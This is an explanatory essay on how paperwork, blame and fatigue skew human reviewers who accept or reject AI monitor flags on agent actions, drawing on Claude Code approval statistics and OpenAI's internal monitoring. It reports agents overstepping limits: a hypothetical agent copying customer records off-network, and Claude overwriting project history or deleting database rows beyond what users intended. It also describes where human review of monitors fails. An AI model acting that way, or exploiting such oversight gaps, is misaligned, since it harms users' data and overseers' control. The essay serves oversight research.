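# Asymmetric override costs in human review of AI monitor flags

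## What does it cost a reviewer to reject a monitor's flag?

Many organisations use automated monitors to look for problems in more activity than their staff could read. Hospitals use them on prescriptions, banks on payments, and security teams on network traffic. AI companies now use them on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing code, running commands and moving files. When a monitor flags something as suspicious, a person often has to decide whether the flag was correct. AI developers use this combination of monitoring and human review to limit the harm that models they do not fully trust could do.

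The override cost is the time, paperwork and expected blame that a reviewer personally takes on by dismissing a monitor's flag. The cost asymmetry is the difference between that and the personal cost of upholding the flag, and the two costs are rarely equal. If dismissing costs much more, reviewers may uphold flags they believe are wrong, and investigators will spend their days on harmless cases. If upholding costs much more, reviewers may quickly dismiss flags that point to real problems.

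### One flag, from the agent's action to the incident team

Suppose an AI agent at a software company is clearing out an old test database and, while doing so, copies a table of customer records to a storage address outside the company's network. A monitor, which is often itself an AI model, reads the log of the agent's actions and marks this one with a flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, for output that a monitoring system has marked as potentially harmful. Hospitals call it an alert, and security teams call it an alarm.

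The flag waits in a queue until a reviewer opens it. If the storage address belongs to a contractor with a right to the records, the reviewer dismisses the flag, which means rejecting it and closing the case. Otherwise the reviewer upholds the flag and escalates the case to the incident team, which investigates and can stop the agent, withdraw its access or undo what it did. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay in this process into three parts, from action to flag, from flag to review and from review to repair. At the AI developer Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read only about 50.

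A false alarm is a flag on a harmless case. A miss is a harmful case that gets through, either because the monitor never flagged it or because the reviewer dismissed a correct flag.

How often a reviewer should uphold a flag depends on the base rate, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. This can be very low even when the monitor is good, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million. If there were also 200 harmful actions and the monitor caught all of them, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

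### An invented company with 2,000 flags a month

A hypothetical company's monitor raises 2,000 flags a month, of which 40 are real and 1,960 are false alarms, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer can uphold a flag with one click, but dismissing one requires filling in a form for 12 minutes and then finding a colleague to sign it. The incident team can handle 200 upheld flags a month.

Reviewers who judged every case correctly would dismiss 1,960 flags and uphold 40. The dismissal forms alone would take them 392 hours, more than two people's full-time work, not counting the reading or their colleagues' time. Upholding the 40 real flags would take one click each. Reviewers have some room for caution, since the incident team could take 160 false alarms as well as the 40 real cases, but any cases beyond those 200 would wait. The company therefore depends on its reviewers to dismiss at least 1,800 flags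 a month, although each dismissal takes them more work than upholding the flag would.

The invented company has no rule limiting how much work each reviewer takes on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the work exceeds that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

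### Time, paperwork and expected blame

Time is the most obvious of the three costs, and it includes more than the time spent filling in the form. To dismiss the flag on the customer records, the reviewer has to find out who owns the storage address, whereas a suspicion is enough to uphold it. How much the extra time matters depends on the reviewer's other work. In a 2025 article on human oversight of generative AI, the consultancy BCG describes managers whose efficiency targets leave too little time for checking, and staff who respond with cursory reviews. This is a practitioner's observation without supporting figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

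Paperwork also takes time, and it requires the reviewer to put a reason into words, ask a colleague for a favour and leave a record with a name on it. According to BCG, reviewers often face tedious administrative steps to justify their belief that a system's answer is wrong, and some organisations may simply require staff to accept the output. Paperwork can also do some good. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who welcomed having to give a reason for rejecting an important alert. It made them at least skim the text, and one doctor said that it added "a little bit of accountability".

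Expected blame is the trouble a reviewer would be in if the decision turned out badly, multiplied by the chance that it will. If a reviewer thinks a wrongly dismissed flag would mean ten hours of meetings and written explanations, and puts the chance of harm at 2%, the expected blame is 12 minutes, the same time the form takes.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this kind of cost mathematically. A person chooses between a safe and a risky action after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The person and the organisation weigh the harm of a mistake equally, but the person also bears a private penalty if the mistake went against the recommendation. For example, a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score, or a doctor who skips a test that the software advised, could face an audit or a public outcry if the decision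 turns out to be wrong.

In an extension, McLaughlin and Spiess replace that penalty with a fixed one for every departure from the recommendation, even when the departure proves right. The form at the invented company is a penalty of this kind. Fear of blame fades as the reviewer becomes surer that the flag is a false alarm, but the form takes 12 minutes however sure the reviewer is. Under a fixed penalty, a person in their model may follow a recommendation they know for certain is wrong. The work is theoretical and does not measure the size of either penalty in any real workplace.

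### When upholding is the dearer choice

Another company could have the same monitor and staff but make it easier to reject a flag than to uphold it. A reviewer there could close a flag with one click, but upholding it would mean writing a long incident report, briefing the incident team and explaining to the agent's owners why their work has stopped. Managers might also blame the reviewer if investigators wasted hours on the case. McLaughlin and Spiess's model allows for penalties both for taking a risk that the algorithm advised against and for playing safe when it advised the risk. They suspect that needless caution is usually penalized less. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may hear from an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit.

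Even a little extra work can change reviewers' decisions. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Some workers only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, while others also had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. Those with the extra step rejected fewer figures, letting more wrong ones through but also throwing out fewer right ones. Their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the rest, and the gap disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

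The extra step replaced one kind of error with the other. That leaves nobody worse off when both errors matter equally, as they did in the task's scoring, but a company that fears a data leak far more than a wasted investigation cannot assume the same. The workers also had no supervisor to fear and little at stake, so the experiment tests the effect of effort but not of blame.

Approving a permission prompt lets the action run and so dismisses the concern, whereas approving a monitor's flag upholds it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This was the default on individual and team plans until August 2026. Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*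 (2026). A reviewer who approved 97% of a monitor's flags would be upholding nearly every concern and sending it to the incident team.

An approval prompt also differs from a flag because it appears for whole classes of action, whether or not anything looks wrong. Refusing still takes more effort than approving, because the user can approve with a keystroke and keep working but has to stop after a refusal to sort out what the agent should do next.

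### Fatigue, trust in the machine and real harm

Alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many unimportant alerts, is the usual explanation for careless review. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, divide it into overload, where people receive more alerts than they can sort, and desensitisation, where the same alert loses its force with repetition. In the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, they found signs of overload. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Responses to newly introduced reminders did not show the decline over the following months that desensitisation would predict.

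Fatigue depends on how many alerts people see and how useful those alerts are. A cost asymmetry is part of the procedure, so even a rested reviewer faces it from the first flag. The two can combine, because tired people tend to choose the easiest option. For a doctor, that normally means dismissing the alert, but for a reviewer at the invented company it means upholding the flag.

The effort needed to dismiss an alert can also change what people believe about it. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed judged an alert's importance by how hard it was to close. "If it was so important, you couldn't click x, right?" one of them asked. A 12-minute form may therefore lead some reviewers to think the flag is important, as well as making them reluctant to fill in the form.

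The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads people to overlook problems the system failed to flag and to act on wrong advice. A reviewer with this bias upholds a false alarm because they believe the monitor is probably right. Under a cost asymmetry, a reviewer may uphold the flag even when fairly sure that the monitor is wrong. Both influences appeared in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures, and this pattern held after the analysis accounted for the extra step of entering a correction.

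A miss and a false alarm also differ in the actual harm they do. If a leak of customer records would cost the company a hundred times as much as an investigation, reviewers ought to uphold even flags that are probably false alarms. Their decision threshold, the probability of harm above which they uphold a flag, should be low. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish this harm from the private penalty because the organisation cares about the leak, but only the reviewer cares about the reprimand. The distinction is less clear for time, because the company also pays for the 12 minutes and might reasonably want to save them.

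None of this is visible in an approval rate. Imagine four reviewers at the invented company who each uphold 95 flags out of 100.

- One has read the cases, thinks that most are false alarms and upholds them to avoid the form. Without the form, most of these flags would end in a dismissal.
- One stopped reading after the first few dozen and now clicks the nearest button. A shorter queue with fewer useless flags might help.
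- One reads each case but takes the monitor's explanation as proof, and might change course after seeing how often the monitor has been wrong.
- One puts the chance of harm at a few percent in nearly every case and upholds because a leak would be so much worse than a wasted investigation. This reviewer is doing what the company should want, at least while the incident team can keep up.

Hospitals usually report the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians reject, but this does little to establish whether the rejections were appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. In the studies where experts re-examined the rejected alerts, they judged between 29% and 100% of the rejections appropriate.

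## How do override costs change the decision of a careful reviewer?

Here, a careful reviewer is someone who reads each case, judges the probability of harm sensibly, and cares about the organisation's losses as much as the organisation does. They are not tired and do not trust the monitor too much. Override costs still change their decisions, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The threshold with and without personal costs

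Let f be what it costs the company when a reviewer upholds a false alarm, which is mostly the incident team's wasted time. Let m be what it costs when a reviewer dismisses a real case. If the probability of harm is p, upholding costs (1 − p) × f on average, because the waste occurs only when the flag is false. Dismissing costs p × m on average. The reviewer should uphold whenever dismissing would cost more, which is the case when

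p > f / (f + m)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If we count costs in wasted investigations, f = 1. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a wasted investigation, m = 19 and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A reviewer who puts the chance of harm at 4% should dismiss the flag, even though one in 25 such dismissals will be a mistake.

Personal costs come in two forms. Some are fixed, such as a form or a phone call, and the reviewer pays them however the case turns out: k_u for upholding and k_d for dismissing. Blame falls on the reviewer only if the choice proves wrong: b_u for upholding a false alarm and b_d for dismissing a real case. Upholding now costs the reviewer k_u + (1 − p) × (f + b_u), and dismissing costs k_d + p × (m + b_d). The threshold becomes

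(f + b_u + k_u − k_d) / (f + m + b_u + b_d)

With f = 1 and m = 19, a few values show how it moves.

| Personal cost | Threshold | Flag at 1% | Flag at 4% | Flag at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | dismiss | dismiss | uphold |
| Form for dismissing, k_d = 0.5 | 2.5% | dismiss | uphold | uphold |
| Longer form for dismissing, k_d = 1 | 0% | uphold | uphold | uphold |
| Report for upholding, k_u = 2 | 15% | dismiss | dismiss | dismiss |
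| Blame for a miss, b_d = 20 | 2.5% | dismiss | uphold | uphold |

Fixed costs affect dismissing and upholding unequally. If a form for dismissing a flag costs the reviewer as much as one wasted investigation, they will send every flag to the incident team. A report for upholding a flag would have to cost 19 times as much before they dismissed one they knew to be real, but a much smaller cost would lead them to dismiss many doubtful flags, as the 15% threshold shows.

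How large a real form is on this scale depends on how the reviewer weighs their own time against the company's losses. If a wasted investigation takes two hours, the 12-minute form at the invented company equals a tenth of an investigation, and the threshold drops only from 5% to 4.5%. But a reviewer who minds the company's losses a tenth as much as their own would treat the same form as a whole wasted investigation, and would uphold every flag. That reviewer still weighs misses against false alarms in the same ratio as the company, but gives their own 12 minutes more weight relative to both.

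Shifting the threshold does harm only by changing decisions on cases between the old value and the new one. Moving it from 5% to 2.5% changes almost nothing if reviewers can nearly always tell that a flag is either certainly false or very probably real. But if hundreds of flags a month look 3% or 4% likely to be real, the same move sends all of them to an incident team that can handle only 200.

### Why paperwork also distorts the easy cases

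The table gives the same threshold for a form that costs 0.5 and for blame of 20, because expected blame at a 2.5% chance of harm is also 0.5. Expected blame falls as the reviewer becomes more confident that there is no harm, reaching 0.02 at a 0.1% chance of harm, while the form still costs 0.5.

Blame alone therefore never lowers the threshold to zero. The threshold is 2.5% with b_d = 20 and would still be 0.1% with b_d = 980, so a reviewer who is certain enough that a flag is false will always dismiss it. But once the fixed cost k_d is greater than f, the reviewer upholds even flags they know to be false. McLaughlin and Spiess think this outcome is less realistic for judges and doctors than for settings where a designer deliberately attaches a cost to every departure from the recommendation.

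The difference matters because many queues consist mostly of easy false alarms. Reviewers who are blamed fairly harshly for mistakes can still clear obvious false alarms quickly, provided they can become sure. But if each override requires a long enough form, even skilled reviewers cannot clear them quickly.

### When looking is worth the trouble

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows the probability of harm without investigating. In practice, someone has to find out who owns the storage address, and a careful reviewer will do that only if the answer might change the decision.

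For a flag at the company's base rate of 2%, a reviewer with no personal costs who did not check would dismiss it, at an expected loss of 2% of 19, or 0.38 of a wasted investigation. A conclusive check removes that loss, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

With the form added, k_d = 1. If the check shows that the flag is real, the reviewer upholds it, as they would have done without checking. If it shows that the flag is false, dismissing it and upholding it both cost 1. Neither result leaves the reviewer better off than upholding the flag unchecked, so the check is worth nothing to them. A reviewer who stops reading is therefore responding correctly to these costs, though they may look lazy or fatigued.

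A form that sets k_d at 0.5 leaves the value of the check almost unchanged, at 0.39. Above 0.6, where the reviewer would uphold a typical flag without reading it, the value falls quickly, to about 0.25 at k_d = 0.75 and to zero at 1. An organisation could therefore lengthen its form several times without seeing any change in how people read, and then lose their attention by adding one more page.

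Blame at first has the opposite effect, making a check more valuable. With b_d = 20, dismissing a flag unread has an expected cost of 2% of 39, or 0.78. A conclusive check is therefore worth 0.78, twice what it was worth before. However, few checks are conclusive. If the penalty were 200, the threshold for upholding a flag would be a chance of harm of about 0.45%. If checking could lower the estimated chance of harm only to 1%, the reviewer would uphold the flag whatever they found, and so would have no reason to check.

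Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The test is worthwhile only if the probability of disease lies between them. For a reviewer with no personal costs and a conclusive check costing 0.1, the thresholds are roughly 0.5% and 90%. The reviewer should dismiss flags below that range and uphold flags above it without reading them. A form costing 0.5 lowers the upper threshold to 80%, and one costing 0.9 eliminates the range. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) finds the same pattern for readers of scientific papers, who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. When verification costs too much, it is never strictly the best choice, so readers choose between ignoring the paper and trusting it.

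The effort of acting on an error can also discourage people from looking for one. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system, decides how hard to check the result, and has to redo the task by hand if they find an error. The gain from checking depends on how often the AI is wrong, how likely the worker is to notice, and how much the worker values redoing the task after accounting for the effort. If redoing it isn't worth the effort, the worker does best not to check at all. Filling in the dismissal form corresponds to redoing the task, because the reviewer has to do it when a check shows that the monitor was wrong.

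Huang and colleagues also find that two workers who differ only slightly in how well they detect errors may behave quite differently, one checking the AI's work and the other passing it straight on. Neither is biased or mistaken about the odds, but the institution can still lose because it bears costs of failure that the worker does not. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real staff, but it suggests some caution about blaming a sudden collapse in review quality on a drop in morale.

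### What a penalty for defiance does to good advice

McLaughlin and Spiess's model also has a designer, who chooses when the algorithm recommends the safe action and when it recommends the risky one. The person who then decides has information of their own. For a reviewer, upholding a flag is the safe action and dismissing it is the risky one, so a flag is a recommendation to take the safe action. The losses, in the letters used above, are as follows.

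| Choice and outcome | Organisation's loss | Person's loss after a safe recommendation | Person's loss after a risky recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice, harmless case | f | f | f + penalty |
| Risky choice, harmful case | m | m + penalty | m |
| Correct choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for dismissing a real flag, b_d in the earlier formula, need not come from a manager. McLaughlin and Spiess show that it also follows from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, if people treat the recommended action as their starting point. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would behave as if b_d were 19, and their threshold would fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

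Under quite general conditions in the model, raising the penalty for an override never makes people follow the recommendation less often, and it never lowers the organisation's expected loss. The person knows things that the algorithm does not, and the organisation loses the benefit of that knowledge whenever fear of the penalty stops the person from acting on it.

In their main example, the person and the algorithm each see a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the case is harmful if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action when its own number is above 0.5. If both kinds of error carry a loss of 1, a person deciding alone takes the risk when their number is 0.5 or less, and the average loss is 0.25. With the recommendation and no penalty for overriding it, the person takes the risk at numbers up to 0.75 if the algorithm recommends it, but only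 up to 0.25 if the algorithm recommends safety, and the average loss falls to 0.125. A penalty so heavy that the person never overrides a safe recommendation raises the average loss to 0.1875, which removes half the benefit of the advice.

The effect of the penalty depends a good deal on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss carries a loss of 19 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the heaviest possible penalty in the same example raises the average loss by less than 3%, because a reviewer so worried about misses already chose the safe option almost every time they were advised to. Fear of blame does the most damage where a careful reviewer would often dismiss the flag, as at the invented company, where reviewers should dismiss 98% of their flags.

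Advice can even be worse than no advice. Suppose a reviewer's own reading puts a case at 4%, and the monitor's flag adds no information. Without the flag, the reviewer would let the case go, and the company's expected loss would be 0.76. With the flag on record and b_d = 20, the reviewer upholds it, and the expected loss rises to 0.96. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations every way of giving recommendations does worse than giving none. They do not say how common these situations are, and a monitor that is much better informed than its reviewers would be unlikely to create one.

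They conclude that if people follow one recommendation too readily, the designer should make the algorithm give it less often. Their proof covers small penalties and assumes, among other things, that the person's private information and the algorithm's are independent. In the example with equal costs and a prohibitive penalty, the best response is to recommend safety in a third of cases instead of half, which cuts the average loss from 0.1875 to about 0.167. The algorithm can also withhold its recommendation when it is least sure. If no penalty applies in those cases, a well-chosen rule for withholding does at least as well as the person alone or the algorithm alone.

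This advice is hard to carry over to monitors. In the model, the person decides every case, with or without a recommendation, so a judge still has to rule on a defendant when the algorithm makes none. Reviewers of AI agents generally see only what the monitor has flagged. If a monitor flagged less often to spare its reviewers, the cases it no longer flagged would get no human review, and some of them would be real problems. The advice fits better where the reviewer sees every case and the monitor can vary how firmly it labels each one.

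*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) starts from the opposite problem, that people follow recommendations too little. It cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, at a cost of nearly 6% of profitability. In the paper's model of repeated decisions, even rare departures from a recommended plan can lead to arbitrarily poor results if the designer assumed that everyone would follow it. Whether reviewers follow recommendations too little or too much, a designer therefore needs to know how they respond before deciding what the system should recommend.

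### Why vigilance gets dearer as errors get rarer

An organisation could try to cancel out these distortions by paying people to be right, but the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more the organisation has to pay for consistent checking of the system's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who found this limit, call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton summarises it in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

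Suppose checking always catches an error but takes effort that a worker values at $1. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the worker's chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, so a bonus of $10 per correct answer makes it worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the bonus has to be $1,000. The employer would pay that bonus on nearly every task, since even a worker who never checked would be right 999 times in a thousand.

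Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. When pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. Other pay formulas can slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on the number of right answers, the required payment still has no upper limit as errors become rarer. Random spot checks do not solve the problem, because most of the work an inspector picks contains no error for a diligent worker to have caught.

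Their remedy is to plant tasks on which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and pay workers a bonus for getting those right. A monitoring team would call these seeded cases, which are cases with known answers that it adds to the queue to test reviewers. If one task in twenty is seeded and the bonus is $20, a worker who checks every task earns an average bonus of $1 per task, however good the AI is. The scheme works only if workers can't recognise the seeded tasks.

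Rewarding reviewers for accuracy gives them less reason to read flags when one answer is nearly always right, even if the monitor is unreliable. At the invented company, where 98% of flags are false, a reviewer paid for accuracy could dismiss every flag unread and be right 98% of the time. If the monitor improved until 98% of its flags were real, the same reviewer could uphold every flag unread and be right just as often. Rewarding accuracy encourages reading most when about half the flags are real, and few monitors of rare events produce flags like that.

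Employers who face this price may make choices they would otherwise think perverse. According to Wharton, they may delay adopting better AI, let it run without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. A less drastic response is to reduce the work of checking. Cachon, quoted in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. For a reviewer of AI agents, that might mean a log that already shows who owns the storage address.

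The theory assumes that people check only as much as it is in their interest to, but many reviewers surely take some pride in catching a real leak. An online fact-checking experiment supports at least the direction of the effect. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

### When an override cost makes decisions better

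So far we have assumed that the reviewer weighs misses as the company does. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the two disagree from the outset, a penalty for overriding the algorithm may improve decisions, although it still keeps some of what the reviewer knows out of them. The same formula shows when such a penalty helps.

Suppose the company sets the cost of a miss at 19, but a reviewer who will never meet the affected customers acts as if it were 4. The reviewer's threshold is then 20%, and they dismiss many flags that the company would want investigated. The company can bring the threshold back to 5% by requiring a form that costs 0.75 for every dismissal, or by adding a penalty of 15 for dismissing a real case.

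The penalty is the better repair because it adds the 15 units of harm that the reviewer was leaving out. The reviewer then faces the same calculation as the company, including the same reasons to look before deciding. A conclusive check of a 2% flag is worth 0.38 to them, as it is to the company. The form corrects the reviewer's threshold but leaves them indifferent to the omitted harm, so the same check is worth only about 0.1 to them. If a company relied on the form, its reviewers would apply the right threshold but seldom read enough to know whether a case met it.

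A practical weakness of blame is that somebody has to discover the miss. If only one wrongly dismissed flag in ten is discovered, the penalty has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, and an organisation may find it hard to impose a penalty equivalent to 150 wasted investigations on one employee. A form takes effect when the reviewer fills it in, whether or not anyone later discovers a miss. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, gives a formal reason why a sensible employer might accept the time wasted on forms. It models an employee who knows more than the employer, and an employer who can attach burdensome procedures to particular choices. Such procedures can be part of the best available contract even when the employer can also vary pay with the choice, as long as pay cannot fall below some minimum.

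Reviewers also differ, but they usually all use the same form. For a colleague who already valued a miss at 19, the form that corrects the indifferent reviewer would lower the threshold from 5% to 1.25%. The penalty would lower it to about 2.9%, a smaller distortion. Either measure makes sense only if most reviewers err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Some reviewers may dismiss too many flags because they trust their own judgment more than the monitor's, not because they care too little. Agarwal and colleagues found that people under-responded to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information. In research that Wharton describes, professional radiologists with access to an AI diagnostic tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. An override cost would push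 such reviewers towards the monitor's answer just as strongly when their own information was better as when it was worse. Showing them how their past accuracy compares with the monitor's would address their overconfidence more directly.

If the company values its reviewers' time as they do, each form is equivalent to 0.75 wasted investigations. The forms for the 1,800 flags that the invented company needs dismissed each month would then be equivalent to 1,350 wasted investigations. Missing all 40 real cases would be equivalent to 760, so the form would do more harm than good even if it prevented every miss. The form could be worthwhile for a monitor whose flags were real one time in five. Out of 100 flags, reviewers would have at most 80 false alarms to dismiss, and the forms would be equivalent to 60 wasted investigations, compared with possible losses of 380 from the 20 real cases. A deliberate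 override cost therefore suits precise monitors and grave harms, where reviewers dismiss flags too readily and the people who receive the upheld flags have time to deal with them.

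## What is known about people who review the actions of AI agents?

The best figures on people reviewing AI agents come from programmers who use Claude Code and review their own agent. They lose time whenever they stop it, and they or their employers suffer the damage if it deletes the wrong files. Staff who review a monitor's flags usually have neither the unfinished work nor the files at stake. The programmers' behaviour is good evidence of how people treat a long run of easy approvals, but only indirect evidence of how staff would treat flags.

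### Approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic reported in an earlier article that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase in either article, but the commands may have become more routine or the users less attentive. It accepts that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but takes the rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

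As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing every command. By writing such a rule once, with little effort, a user dismisses a whole class of concerns in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that users had not already removed.

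The same users may look harder at other kinds of request, as Anthropic infers from the 39% rejection rate for plans, but the gap between the two rates does not measure vigilance, because people were judging different things and their answers had different consequences. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as wanting a different design. Rejecting a plan also loses little, because the agent has not started the work, while accepting a bad one can waste an afternoon of the programmer's time.

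### One dangerous command per tester

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

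The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The overlap between the two can be calculated from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If an objection from either the tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. On these commands, a person clicking through prompts caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. People might do better if they saw only the few cases that a classifier was unsure about, but the study did not test this.

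Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. They stopped about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, dangerous or not. The two groups are different, but it seems that after 50 prompts, testers were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than any other.

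The decline has at least two possible explanations. Testers may have tired of the prompts, or those who had seen 50 of them may have worked fastest and read least from the start. Placing the dangerous command at a random point in the session would rule out the second explanation, but Anthropic does not say in its article whether this was done.

### Why the testers approved

Reviewers might let an action run because refusing, unlike approving, interrupts their work. The extra effort is large relative to the seconds that each decision takes.

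But several other things pushed the testers the same way. Only one command in a whole session was bad, so reading any single prompt closely had little value. Approving had become a habit, and a person can press a familiar key before taking in the text. The testers also had little at stake, since the code was not theirs and ruining the test environment would not hurt them. The only factor likely to have made them more careful than usual was knowing that they were being evaluated.

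The study cannot separate these causes because every tester worked under all of them. To isolate the effect of effort, the researchers would have needed to let some testers approve or refuse with one key and make others type a reason before approving. To isolate the effect of rarity, they would have needed to show some testers a dangerous command every few prompts. Beck and colleagues varied effort and found at most a small effect, so the effort of refusing may not explain most of the 910 approvals.

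The article also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, which is needed to assess their judgment. A tester who blocked 14% of all commands at random would have caught about 14% of the dangerous ones without reading any of them. If testers refused harmless commands about as rarely as ordinary users refuse prompts, they were distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent, at least early on.

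Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. It had commercial reasons to want the switch, since the same article advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes. This is no reason to doubt the counts, which are specific and lopsided, but it did shape the comparison. Anthropic set out to learn whether the classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, not how well people could review if someone designed the task to help them.

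The article's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, the percentages also depend partly on what the safety systems tended to flag in each mode.

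### What the person still knows better

The classifier's mistakes suggest that a human reviewer is most useful for judging whether the user agreed to an action. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

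The user knows what they meant by such a request, which the classifier can only infer. The study of paid testers could not show this advantage because the dangerous command was unrelated to anything the tester had asked for. Anthropic's advice reflects the user's advantage. The company called the classifier arguably a step backwards for anyone who really does check each action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

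In Claude Code's auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if no user is present. A false alarm therefore normally leads to one retry and doesn't reach the user unless the blocks continue.

Those disputes should contain far more real danger than ordinary prompts do. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' everyday use. If such errors were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. They aren't, because an agent that retries the same job can trigger the same error three times, so some of the disputes will still be false alarms. Even so, a user who gets control back this way has much more reason to read the next prompt than one facing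 a fiftieth routine request.

The users' approval rate at that point would be close to a true dismissal rate, because a machine has flagged the action and the user has to accept or reject the flag. Neither article gives this rate.

For some actions, auto mode also makes the override a separate step. The classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Leaving auto mode is quick, since it takes only a key combination, but the user has to decide to do it and can't do it out of habit by pressing the same key that approved earlier prompts.

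### How flags reach people at OpenAI

Unlike Claude Code's users, staff who review flags inside AI companies see a small selection of actions, after they have happened, by agents that other people are running.

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. An AI model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of an agent's work, including its written reasoning, and grades anything suspicious by severity. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the more severe cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

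The system read tens of millions of these records over five months, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately works towards hidden aims. About 1,000 reached the moderate level and went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which employees provoke bad behaviour to test the safeguards.

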